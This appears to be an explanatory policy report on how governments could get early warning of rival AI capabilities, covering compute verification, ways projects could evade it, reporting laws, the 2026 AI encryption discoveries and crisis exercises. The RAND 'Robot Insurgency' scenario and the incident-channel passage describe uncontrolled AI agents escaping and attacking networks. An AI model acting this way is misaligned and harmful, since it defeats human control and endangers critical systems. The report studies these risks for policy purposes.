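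| Method | What it needs | When it could be ready | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews and protection for whistleblowers | access to staff | with little preparation | small, loyal teams |
| Counting chips on site | access to data centres | immediately, if governments agree | chips nobody declared |
| Power meters and other sensors | sensors and trusted computers to analyse the data | after more research | small jobs within the margin of error |
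| Chips that report their location | secure new chips, or devices fitted to old ones | two to three years or more | chips without the device |
| Random checks of recorded work | guarded sites and recording equipment | weeks or months to install, but parts still need development | undeclared sites |

The simplest version of chip accounting is a register of every AI chip, its owner and its location. Inspectors would visit the data centres, check that a random sample of the chips is there, and leave cameras to check that nobody moves them. This requires no new technology, but governments would have to let foreign inspectors into some of their most sensitive buildings.

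Chips could also report their location by exchanging signals with servers around the world, since the delays would show roughly how far away each chip was. Each chip proves its identity with a secret digital key, so a thief who extracted the key could make another computer answer in its place. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips would withstand a leading state's attempt to extract the key. They estimate that secure new chips would take at least two years to develop, and then more than a year to make up a large share of the chips in use. A tamper-proof device fitted next to existing chips might take one to two years to develop and another year to produce and install.

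Another of their proposals limits what chips can do instead of locating them. Inspectors would divide a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group but very slow ones to the outside. The slow connections could carry text for customers but not the much larger amounts of data that chips exchange during large training runs. A single group would need about three years for the fine-tuning run of 5 × 10^24 FLOP, but only about ten weeks to use the 220,000 chip-hours that $1 million buys, so smaller fine-tuning projects would still be practical.

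Baker and colleagues propose six layers of checks on an AI agreement: on-chip security features, devices that tap the data passing between chips, power sensors, whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. Each layer could in principle check the whole agreement if the others failed. The scheme covers only work that uses thousands of chips for several months, partly to avoid intruding on other computers. A fine-tuning run on 1,450 chips for 100 days is close to that threshold, and a shorter or smaller run would fall below it.

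Small runs are difficult to catch with power sensors. Inspectors would measure how much work the chips did, subtract the declared work and look for a remainder. At a site with 145,000 chips, a 1% measurement error would be as large as the entire fine-tuning run.

Checking recorded work can be more sensitive. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft by Cankaya from MIRI, proposes devices that copy all the data entering and leaving a group of servers. For each batch of data, the device computes a hash, a short code that changes if anybody alters the data but doesn't reveal its content. The foreign inspectors receive only the hashes, and the data centre's owner keeps the data. Later the inspectors pick some hashes at random, and the owner must feed the matching data into isolated computers inside the data centre. These repeat the original computation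 and check that it followed the rules. Each side supplies its own computers, and no result leaves the building unless they agree.

If 1% of the recorded jobs break the rules, and a check always detects such a job, 300 random checks have a 95% chance of catching at least one. If only 0.1% break the rules, 300 checks have a 26% chance, and reaching 95% takes 3,000. The number of checks needed doesn't depend on the size of the data centre, so the method remains practical at large sites.

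Cankaya wants the system to take weeks or months to install and to cost less than a tenth as much as the hardware it monitors. Much of the equipment exists, but some parts do not, including a tamper-resistant filter that removes hidden messages from network traffic. A software fault could also cause a failed check, so the two governments would have to agree in advance how to investigate one. The draft cites the mistaken intelligence about Iraq's weapons as an example of what can happen when a government reads too much into ambiguous technical evidence.

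The method also works only if inspectors can tell forbidden from permitted fine-tuning. That would be hard when the fine-tuning is for hacking, since much of the training data might look like ordinary programming. The checks are also limited to places where the equipment is installed, so a state that plans to cheat could fine-tune on 1,450 chips somewhere else.

### Would outsiders notice the project that matters?

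A large secret project would probably be found, because it would need land, power, chips and hundreds of people, and hiding one of these tends to create new signs elsewhere. Baker and colleagues give the example of a state that puts its data centre underwater to avoid satellites. It may have to hire one of the few companies that have built such sites, whose employees could reveal the project. To illustrate with invented numbers, if four kinds of evidence each had an independent 40% chance of exposing a large project, the chance that at least one did would be 87%. If each had a 5% chance, as might be the case for a small project, that chance would be 19%. But a state that hides one sign well will probably hide the others well too, so the true chance for a large project may be lower than this calculation suggests.

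A secret project would have fewer chips than an open one, so it would progress more slowly and give outsiders more time to find it.

The opposing view is that decisive progress may not require a large secret site. A method that cuts the computing needed to a tenth would shrink the large run to about 14,500 chips and 20 MW, which is too small for satellites to find reliably. Only a few people might know the method. A rival with stolen weights would need even less computing. Projects this hard to detect would also weaken Hendrycks and colleagues' plan to deter dangerous projects by threatening sabotage, because a state can't threaten a project it doesn't know about.

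The disagreement is about whether a dangerous new capability requires a large new training run. OpenAI tried to teach gpt-oss hacking by fine-tuning it and had little success, which suggests that fine-tuning a mediocre model isn't enough and favours the view that a large run is needed. But a rival that steals a model already good at hacking doesn't have to teach it much. Outside observation therefore protects much better against a rival that develops a capability alone than against one that steals it.

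Even a large training run may leave few new signs if the rival already has a large data centre, as the leading Chinese and American developers do. Foreign governments know about many of these sites and can estimate their size, but not what developers are running there in a given month. The rival would only have to hide what the run is for, and most evidence of that comes from people and messages.

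Suppose a rival takes 24 months to build a site and three months to train a model there. A government that correctly identifies the project after nine months has 18 months of warning. If the rival uses an existing data centre instead, the project takes three months, and an informant who convinces the government after two months gives it one month of warning. If a team of 20 fine-tunes stolen weights on 1,450 chips and nobody talks, the government may not learn of the model until it is used in an attack.

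## What must developers tell governments before a new capability is used?

If the law requires developers to report a project, a government doesn't have to detect it from outside. Under the reporting rules of late 2026, governments get some notice that a large model is coming but little about what it can do, and none of the rules binds a foreign military laboratory. When AI models found weaknesses in internet encryption that year, the US government learned of them from OpenAI and Anthropic, which apparently had no legal duty to report them.

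### The European Union's two-week rule

The EU's AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP carries systemic risk, meaning that it could cause harm on a large scale. Article 52 requires the provider, the company that develops the model and puts it on the EU market, to notify the European Commission within two weeks of when the model meets the threshold or the provider learns that it will. In its July 2025 guidelines, the Commission expects providers to estimate total training compute before the main training run begins.

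Suppose a training run uses 5 × 10^25 FLOP, spread evenly over 100 days, so it crosses the threshold on day 20. A provider that knows the total on the first day and takes the full two weeks allowed notifies the Commission 86 days before training ends. If it realises only on day 20, it has until day 34, which is 66 days before training ends. Testing after training adds to the time before release in both cases. But the Commission learns mainly that the model is large, because nobody knows yet whether it will be able to break into networks.

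The provider of such a model must also test it, reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, gives companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including a theft of weights, and two days to report that their model has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure. Both periods start when the company becomes aware of the incident, so a company that discovers a theft after a year still has five days to report it.

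Article 2 of the EU AI Act exempts research and development before a model reaches the market, as well as systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. A company that keeps a model for its own research and never offers it in the EU may therefore not have to tell the European Commission anything about it.

### Modified models

The guidelines also cover companies that modify somebody else's model. A company that makes a significant change becomes the provider of a new model. The Commission's indicative criterion for a significant change is that the modification used more than a third of the compute that trained the original.

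Take an open-weight model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, and a company that trains it further with 5 × 10^24. At the chip speed assumed earlier, that is 1,450 chips running for 100 days. The ratio is

5 × 10^24 / 5 × 10^25 = 0.1,

while a third of the original compute would be about 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP. By this criterion the modifier doesn't become a provider and doesn't have to notify the Commission, even if it trained the model only in hacking. The Commission could still argue that a smaller modification changed the model's risks enough to count, but it would first have to learn of the modification.

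The original provider must still assess and protect its own model and report serious incidents. If the modifier sells a product built on the modified model in the EU, it must follow the Act's rules for AI products, such as telling people that they are talking to a machine. These duties would not alert the Commission to a new hacking skill, and they do not apply to a foreign military laboratory that keeps the modified model to itself.

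The result changes if the modifier doesn't know how much compute the original took and can't estimate it. For a model with systemic risk, the guidelines then set the threshold at a third of 10^25 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^24. The same modification exceeds that, so the modifier would have to notify the Commission. Oddly, a company that knows the original took a very large amount of compute has fewer duties than one that doesn't know how much it took.

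The criterion also allows larger modifications as models grow. Someone could modify a model trained with 5 × 10^26 FLOP using 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP and stay below a third of the original training compute, even though that is 16 times the threshold for a new model. Further training by the original developer doesn't restart the process either, because it counts as part of the same model's life under the guidelines.

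### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, and its strictest rules apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments by the time they release a new model. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule.

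The summaries on internal use could reveal an unreleased capability. But a developer that assesses a risk the day after sending one summary could wait three months to send the next. If rivals are seven months behind, that leaves about four months of warning, minus the time the office takes to tell anyone else. The definition of catastrophic risk is also narrow. It requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. It covers a cyberattack only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight, so a model that helps human hackers might not qualify.

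Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the same office, and 24 hours to alert an authority such as the police if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. But stolen weights count as a critical safety incident only if the theft results in death or injury. A developer that discovers a foreign intelligence service has copied its weights may therefore not have to report the theft under this law until someone gets hurt. The penalty is up to $1 million per violation. A company that fine-tunes another developer's model isn't covered unless its own training also exceeds 10^26 FLOP.

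New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. As amended in 2026, it largely follows California's law, but it gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. Reports go to an office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

### The revoked federal rule and the voluntary accord

The US government briefly had a rule that gave earlier notice. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report on any model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, starting when they intended to train it. They had to describe their plans, the results of their safety tests and how they protected the weights. They also had to report computing clusters with roughly 100,000 or more H100s.

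In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed quarterly reports covering a company's plans for the following six months. If a training run took 100 days, the government could have had up to nine months' notice of a finished model. The department never completed the rule, and President Trump revoked the executive order behind it on 20 January 2025. The order set no penalty, but it relied on the Defense Production Act, which allows a fine of up to $10,000 or up to a year in prison for wilfully refusing to supply information.

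In September 2026 President Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) describes commitments on internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. None of these commitments by itself requires a company to tell the government about a new capability by a particular date, and a company that breaks the accord faces no legal penalty.

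### Filing rules in China

China's main filing rules apply to services offered to the public. Under measures from 2023, companies whose generative AI services could influence public opinion must carry out a security assessment and file details of their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China. The filing is due within ten working days of launch, although in practice regulators expect companies to register chatbots before releasing them to the public. Companies that fail to file can be fined up to 100,000 yuan. The measures don't cover organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public, so a military laboratory doesn't have to file. The rules also don't require Beijing to share filings with other governments.

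A Chinese rule from 2021 may matter more for hacking. It requires companies to report flaws in their own products to the industry ministry within two days. If an AI model finds a flaw in a Chinese company's software and someone reports it to the company, the ministry may know about it before users have a fix.

The table lists the main duties, starting with those that can give notice before a capability is used.

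| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US order of 2023 (revoked) | plan to train above 10^26 FLOP | ongoing; quarterly under the proposal | Commerce Department | $10,000 or a year in prison |
| EU AI Act, Article 52 | training above 10^25 FLOP | two weeks | European Commission | 3% of turnover or €15 million |
| SB 53, internal use | assessment of catastrophic risk | every three months by default | California's emergency office | $1 million per violation |
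| SB 53, release | new model above 10^26 FLOP | by release day | the public | $1 million per violation |
| China's algorithm filing | public service that can influence opinion | ten working days after launch | Cyberspace Administration | 100,000 yuan |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | serious incident | without undue delay | AI Office | 3% of turnover or €15 million |
| SB 53, incidents | critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | California's emergency office, or police | $1 million per violation |
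| RAISE Act | critical safety incident | 72 hours | New York's financial regulator | $1 million, then $3 million |

### The encryption discoveries

Much of the internet's encryption depends on calculations that are easy to do but extremely hard to reverse. RSA, the oldest widely used system, relies on the difficulty of factoring the product of two very large prime numbers. Elliptic curve cryptography, the default in modern browsers and phones, relies on a different problem. A large enough quantum computer could solve both, so the US standards agency NIST has issued replacements called post-quantum cryptography. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that a June 2026 executive order gave US agencies until 2035 to finish switching, with deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for the most important systems.

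In the months before December 2026, researchers testing unreleased models at OpenAI and Anthropic separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption now in use. The companies say they promptly told the US government. They withheld the methods and exact dates from their joint statement, which OpenAI published on 5 December.

*The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes public rumours by late November that AI was close to settling P versus NP, the question of whether every problem with easily checked answers is also easy to solve. On 30 November Anthropic published a different result, a theoretical attack on lattice-based cryptography, which underlies some of the new post-quantum standards. Anthropic had first shown the work to outside cryptographers and the US government. The attack is far from practical. In ITPro's *Anthropic research does not threaten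 post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC*, the IBM cryptographer Vadim Lyubashevsky says that even 2^1000 operations on a quantum computer would fall well short of what it needs.

On 2 December the NSA announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some encryption now in use. It urged operators of classified and military networks to speed up their move to post-quantum standards. The same day the NSA, CISA and the White House's cyber office issued a joint statement calling for faster upgrades across government and industry. The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* notes that the joint statement doesn't identify the affected systems. Late that evening eight companies, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, backed the advice after private briefings, according to Sabin and Olson (2026) in *Do not ignore this. Do not underestimate it*.

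The public did not yet know who had made the discoveries. A US official had said only that the warning didn't concern Anthropic's published work, according to Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*. On 5 December, OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed that the warning referred to their findings and said that the post-quantum standards don't share the weaknesses.

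### What remains unconfirmed

Neither the companies nor the agencies have named the weakened systems. When asked what administrators should assume is affected, Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, singled out RSA and elliptic curve cryptography. He may have been giving cautious advice rather than describing the discoveries. In its guidance, the NSA doesn't describe either method as broken, and it suggests RSA with 3,072-bit keys as a stopgap for systems that can't switch yet. That would be strange advice if the agency expected such keys to fail soon.

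The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to suspend their cryptography research. The NSA did not immediately respond to questions about this, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026). Head Topics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research* summarises a German article that relies on the Financial Times. According to this third-hand account, the agency wanted only small teams to do the research, in close coordination with it, and asked for this before the rumours began. In their statement, the companies don't mention a request, but they defend testing models for cryptography skills because early discovery gives defenders time to act.

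It is also unclear whether any law or commitment required the companies to report the weaknesses. The EU's notification rule depends on compute, a discovery during testing is not clearly a serious incident, and California's definition of catastrophic risk doesn't clearly cover a mathematical result. Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, invoked the companies' commitments under the White House accord. But the companies may have reported the weaknesses before they signed it, and outsiders can't tell without the dates.

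### A significant threat, but not an immediate one

The two official statements of 2 December seem to conflict. In its own announcement, the NSA described the discoveries, alongside quantum computing, as "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information". In its joint statement with the other two agencies, it wrote that recent advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". Reuters acknowledged in its report in Hindustan Times' *‘Do not ignore this’* that it could not reconcile the two.

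Both can be true, because a weakness can be serious before anyone can exploit it on a large scale. The joint statement's wording also allows for an attack that is immediate but not widespread, such as an intelligence service decrypting a few valuable messages. Even a distant threat matters if spies are already storing messages that must stay secret for decades. Britain's government accepted both descriptions the next day, according to CNA's *Britain says AI advances pose encryption threat but risk not immediate*. But neither American statement includes a date or a probability, so a bank couldn't tell from them whether it had months or years to act.

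### Who knew, and when

The known dates allow only a rough comparison of how much notice each party had.

| Who | When they learned | What they learned |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic | in the months before December | their own findings |
| US government | soon after, by the companies' account | the weaknesses |
| Other large technology companies | by 2 December | what the private briefings covered |
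| British government | no date; it commented on 3 December | not public |
| Everyone else | 2 December | that weaknesses exist |
| Everyone else | 5 December | which two companies found them |

Nobody has published an estimate of when a rival could exploit the weaknesses, so warning time is unknown. For example, if the companies made the discoveries on 1 September 2026 and a rival needs seven months to repeat them, the rival could use them from 1 April 2027. Someone who accepted the public warning on 2 December would have had four months of warning. OpenAI and Anthropic have moved the migration of their own systems from several years away to the first half of 2027, with critical systems due to finish earlier. In this example, a system that switches at the end of June 2027 would be three months late, and one that switches at the end of 2030 would be 45 months late.

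The seven-month figure is the usual lag between AI models. A rival might need years to make a single mathematical discovery, or might already have found the same weaknesses. It might also steal the findings, although OpenAI and Anthropic say they have restricted access to them and tightened security around their most capable models.

The public warning may have shortened the time a rival needs. Researchers everywhere now know there is something to find, and Prince's answer gave them two places to start looking.

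## Would a warning be believed and acted on in time?

Decision-makers may overlook good evidence of a rival's progress or overreact to weak evidence. Before DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, public signs pointed to the company's progress, yet senior American officials said the model had surprised them. Eighteen months later, another Chinese model, Kimi K3, caused more alarm within days than tests of its hacking ability justified. Even governments that judge a warning correctly may need months or years to carry out their response.

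### DeepSeek R1

The Cipher Brief's opinion article *Lessons for U.S. Intelligence from the 'DeepSeek Surprise'* lists what a careful observer could have known about DeepSeek. Chinese media had published admiring profiles of the company since 2023, the year it was founded, describing its large new office and its aim of building artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. Its home city, Hangzhou, offered AI developers up to 250 million yuan (about $34 million) a year towards computing costs. The research firm SemiAnalysis had published several articles about DeepSeek's capabilities.

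Some people inside the US government had noticed too. The article cites reports that Pentagon employees used DeepSeek's chatbot as early as autumn 2024. But senior policymakers from both the Biden and Trump administrations, and many leading AI developers, said DeepSeek's success surprised them. The article infers that intelligence agencies had not gone beyond initial research to warn of DeepSeek's achievement. That is plausible, though much of the agencies' work is classified, and an official who ignored a warning has a reason to claim surprise. If no senior official accepted a warning before the release, warning time was zero at best.

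According to the article, the agencies' priorities and procedures are to blame. Most of their analysts work on traditional threats. Analysts who want to talk to American companies must first complete extensive paperwork, because the agencies treat such conversations as foreign intelligence collection. This makes it hard to consult the people best able to judge a rival's model.

The signs also look clearer in hindsight. Other start-ups presumably had flattering press coverage and subsidies, so these were weak evidence of which company would succeed. DeepSeek's earlier model, V3, was much better evidence because anyone could test it. It came out about a month before R1, which would have allowed a short warning.

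### Kimi K3

When Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026, the alarm came much faster. Within days, Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, published a report titled "China has caught up in frontier AI". *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026) quotes his claim that the gap, usually put at six to eight months, had narrowed to "something approaching a matter of weeks".

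Fedasiuk's gap of weeks may have been a fair description of some general tests, but it was a poor guide to hacking. In tests by Artificial Analysis, Kimi K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and only the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI did better. But British and American government tests found its hacking skills well behind those of the best American models.

Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, argues in the newsletter ChinaTalk that such alarm depends more on perception than on the measured lag. On a trip to Washington, Qian asked people who wanted a larger American lead how large it should be, and nobody had a clear answer.

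Qian thinks people often mistake China's ambitions for achievements and its resources for capabilities. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, for instance, but can't use the extra power for AI without more advanced chips. Well-known researchers have returned to China, but of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025. Qian thinks many Americans are still reacting to DeepSeek and suspect that China has an advantage the benchmarks don't show.

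That suspicion has some basis, because outsiders can't test private models and the measured hacking lag did shrink in 2026. But overestimating a rival can also lead to bad decisions. Qian quotes Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who argues that democracies can slow AI development only by as much as their lead over Chinese projects. If the lead is seven months and officials believe it is three weeks, they will reject almost all of the slowdown that their lead allows. If they make the opposite mistake, they may slow down for months and let the rival overtake them.

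### RAND's crisis exercises

RAND has run a series of exercises to find out what American officials would need in an AI crisis. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) describes the two-hour format, which requires no preparation. RAND selects 10 to 16 participants for their careers and knowledge, and they discuss a crisis and recommend a response to the President. A facilitator playing the National Security Advisor gives them new information halfway through. Note-takers record what the participants want to know, which capabilities they lack and which plans they wish they had. The scenarios include Cyber Surprise, in which China suddenly has a new cyber capability, and Two Moonshots, about a race to AGI.

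RAND ran the Two Moonshots exercise six times. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), which shares its main title with another report, summarises the results. Participants first read intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. They then learned that a leading American company claimed to have reached AGI and wanted the government's support.

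Participants had to judge whether China's timetable was realistic and whether the company's claim was true. They wanted the government to be able to assess domestic and foreign AI developments and quickly judge whether reaching AGI first would bring a lasting advantage. They also wanted an agreed way for the government to work with AI companies. Many recommended investing in the industry and relaxing energy regulations, and some looked for ways to give AI developers access to sensitive or even classified data.

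Participants disagreed about China. Those who mainly feared falling behind wanted to speed up American development or hinder China's, while those who worried more about AI safety were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with Beijing. Participants' estimates of the time left to act depended on what they meant by AGI. Those who expected the first country to reach AGI to gain a decisive advantage favoured more aggressive measures, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures.

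Another scenario, Robot Insurgency, begins with a massive cyberattack that the government can't trace. In four runs, participants favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or an AI acting on its own. After about a week of game time, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible. They wanted faster ways to trace an attack, backup systems for critical infrastructure and a detailed plan, and said the United States had not done the thinking such a plan requires. A real government would face the same problem if the first sign of a rival's new capability was an attack.

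These exercises are better evidence of what officials would ask for than of what they would do, because nobody faces real consequences for overreacting in a game. Participants in Two Moonshots also received a clear report at the start of a 12-month Chinese programme, so the detection delay was almost zero. By contrast, the signs of DeepSeek's progress were scattered and ambiguous. Smith and colleagues say each scenario would need to be run more times to judge which policies are best.

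RAND's participants also respond to a script instead of an opponent. *Red Kraken*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a July 2026 exercise in which an AI agent played the Chinese government against members of two congressional committees. CSIS had trained the agent on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations. The agent can react to the players, but past operations may be a poor guide to what China would do with a new capability.

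In some earlier games the players competed directly. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) reports that theft of weights or algorithmic secrets was one of the most common events in all of them. Players often discovered only near the end of a game that a rival had stolen their work.

### Why a rival may doubt a true warning

Sometimes a developer wants to warn its rival, for example that a new type of model is dangerous and both should pause to make it safe. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, a 2026 theoretical paper, studies two competing AI laboratories in this situation. Each has private evidence about the risk and decides whether to start a safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other. The results depend on the assumptions that safety work is expensive, that each laboratory fears losing its position in the race and that each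 can choose what evidence to disclose.

A laboratory that receives a warning knows that the sender would benefit if it slowed down, so it may suspect exaggeration. The following numbers are invented and don't come from the paper. Suppose the receiver thinks there is a 10% chance that the danger is real. The sender would certainly warn about a real danger, and would warn about an unreal one with probability f. After a warning, the receiver should put the chance of real danger at

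0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × f).

Suppose a laboratory thinks there is a 10% chance that a rival is about to make a sudden capability jump, and is sure it would be warned of a real one. If it sees a 5% chance of getting the same warning when no jump is coming, the warning should raise its estimate to 69%. If it suspects manipulation and puts the chance of a false warning at 50%, its estimate should rise to only 18%. The same true warning might therefore persuade a laboratory that trusts the sender and fail to persuade one that doesn't.

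The paper finds that selectively disclosing evidence to make a warning look more severe can undermine trust in shared evidence. A warning is most credible if the receiver is already close to verifying it independently. In the example, a receiver that could repeat the sender's tests would expose most false warnings, so the sender would have less reason to make them and f would fall. Letting a rival verify a warning is difficult when it concerns a dangerous capability, because the evidence that would convince the rival may also help it build the capability. When OpenAI and Anthropic announced their encryption discoveries, they withheld the methods, so most people had to take their word for it.

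The paper's other result is that a laboratory needs more evidence to act on its own warning when doing so would let a rival get ahead. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a safety project costs 10 and would prevent an accident costing 100. The project is worthwhile if the chance of an accident is above 10%. If the laboratory would also lose 40 by stopping work while a rival carries on, the threshold rises to 50%. At a risk of 30%, neither laboratory would stop alone, although both would be better off if both stopped.

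If the rival had already stopped, the laboratory would have no position to lose, and the threshold would be 10% again. At 30%, two racing laboratories therefore keep racing, while two that have already stopped have a reason to stay stopped. The paper calls this a hysteresis trap (hysteresis means that a system's state depends on its past). The example leaves out the temptation to race ahead while the rival is paused, which would make stopping harder.

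Import AI (2026), a newsletter by Jack Clark of Anthropic, describes another model that includes this temptation. In it, two firms with little trust in each other always race until disaster. With intermediate trust, they may stop immediately or race to disaster, and with high trust, rational firms almost always stop. The firms will keep an agreement to stop without outside enforcement only if each can detect quickly enough that the other is still racing.

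Even an accident might not persuade the laboratories to stop. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) predicts that a limited disaster would have little effect on a winner-takes-all race unless it changed the incentives, for instance by prompting governments to make developers liable for harm. Such a disaster could even speed up the race. All three papers are theoretical, and real laboratories also have employees and regulators who might force them to act.

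### Deterrence by sabotage

The deterrence plan in *Superintelligence Strategy* depends on governments receiving warnings they believe. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang define superintelligence as AI that surpasses people in nearly every domain, and expect the first state to control it to gain overwhelming power. Any state that sees a rival approaching superintelligence would therefore sabotage the project. If every state expects this, none should try to build superintelligence alone. Hendrycks and his co-authors call this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

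Nuclear deterrence relies on a state's ability to retaliate after an attack, and an attack is hard to miss. Under MAIM, a state has to sabotage a rival's project before it succeeds, so it needs to know how close the project is. Warning time must be longer than the time needed to prepare and carry out the sabotage.

*Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, argues that governments would often see too little of a rival's AI progress. Spies can count chips and data centres, but progress may come from a better algorithm, as it did with DeepSeek R1. Intelligence agencies would also have many laboratories to watch, and a breakthrough might happen faster than they could confirm it. Espionage could itself raise tensions, because an agent who can monitor a rival's progress can probably also steal its secrets.

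Governments might also misread what they see. In the commentary's hypothetical example, the United States sees China stockpiling chips and concludes that China is racing ahead, when it is only preparing a national cloud computing service. American sabotage could then provoke retaliation. American agencies might instead miss a powerful new model design and do nothing. China could encourage that mistake by spreading false information to look less advanced. A state that expects to be attacked might also attack first.

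*Superintelligence Strategy* answers some of these objections. It calls for ways to distinguish destabilising projects from acceptable uses, so that states don't attack data centres that only serve consumers. It predicts that spying on and sabotaging a rival's project will be relatively easy, and suggests that AI could help with verification in the far future, when development may be less centralised. The commentary argues that such tools don't exist yet and might arrive only after a rival has passed the critical point. That argument seems strong, because deterrence would be needed most before the tools exist.

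China may get earlier warnings of American projects than the United States gets of Chinese ones. According to AI Frontiers, Chinese spies can probably get into American laboratories more easily than American spies can get into Chinese ones. The United States can download and study China's open-weight models, but this doesn't reveal what Chinese developers keep private.

More accurate information doesn't always make a race safer. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, another theoretical study, finds that states compete less if they learn that they are far apart, but drastically cut safety if they learn that they are close. Overall, public information reduces the risk except when winning is highly decisive, as Hendrycks and colleagues expect it to be with superintelligence.

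### The cost of false alarms

Dangerous secret projects are probably much rarer than harmless ones that resemble them, so even a good warning system could produce mostly false alarms. Suppose an intelligence agency watches 100 projects, two of which are secretly training a model to attack foreign networks. Its methods flag 80% of the dangerous projects and 5% of the harmless ones. On average, it will raise 1.6 correct alarms and 4.9 false ones, so each alarm has about a 25% chance of being correct.

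If the agency waits for a second, independent sign with the same error rates, the chance that an alarm is correct rises to 84%. But the agency then catches only 64% of the dangerous projects, and if the second sign takes three months to arrive, it loses three months of warning time.

| Evidence required | Dangerous projects caught | Alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| One sign | 80% | 25% |
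| Two independent signs | 64% | 84% |

A 25% chance that a warning is correct is enough to justify patching important systems, which is useful even if the alarm is false. Even an 84% chance is a very poor reason to attack a data centre, because about one attack in six would hit a harmless project. Governments can therefore start low-risk measures early and wait for better evidence before taking dangerous ones. But after repeated false alarms, officials might demand more evidence, which would lengthen the detection delay for a real threat.

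In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) recommend measures that help avoid disaster whatever course AI takes and keep the government's long-term options open. A government that follows this advice depends less on identifying the right project in time.

### The US–China incident channel

Direct communication could prevent some false alarms from turning into crises. In May 2026 Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks, according to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank. On 25 September the White House announced a regular dialogue and a separate channel for reporting incidents.

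*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces both governments' wording. The American statement refers to "SI incidents", where SI stands for super intelligence, Trump's preferred term for AI in general. The Chinese statement, published a day later, refers to "AI incidents". The two terms probably mean the same thing, but neither passage defines an incident.

In November the governments were still building the channel. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they were establishing it. On 12 November EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) described it as "proposed". Trump and Xi met again in China later that month. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that, according to Bessent, the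 two leaders agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement from the talks included this.

The planned US-China channel on AI has a narrow purpose. Report's *США и Китай создают прямой канал связи по вопросам искусственного интеллекта* (2026), a Russian-language account based on the official text of Bessent's speech, says each country would use it to notify the other about serious incidents involving its own models. This could help if one country's AI agents escaped and attacked the other's networks, as in Robot Insurgency. But a government that has secretly trained a hacking model has no incident to report and good reason to stay silent. If the other government asked about the model, the government asking would have to decide whether to believe the answer.

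### How long responses take

Once a government or company accepts a warning, its response can take from days to years. A software fix, for instance, protects only the computers that have it, and many users are slow to install it. Microsoft released a fix for a serious Windows flaw on 14 March 2017. On 12 May, 59 days later, the WannaCry attack used that flaw to infect computers around the world that still lacked the fix.

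New rules and agreements usually take longer. The Commerce Department took more than ten months just to propose detailed rules under President Biden's 2023 reporting order. The US–China incident channel was still unfinished six months after the leaders first called for talks.

The table combines completed periods with official plans. Each row is a single case, so these are examples rather than typical times.

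| Response | Start | Outcome or deadline | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installing a Windows fix | March 2017 | many computers still unprotected in May | more than 8 weeks |
| Setting up US–China talks and an incident channel | May 2026 | channel unfinished in November | at least 6 months |
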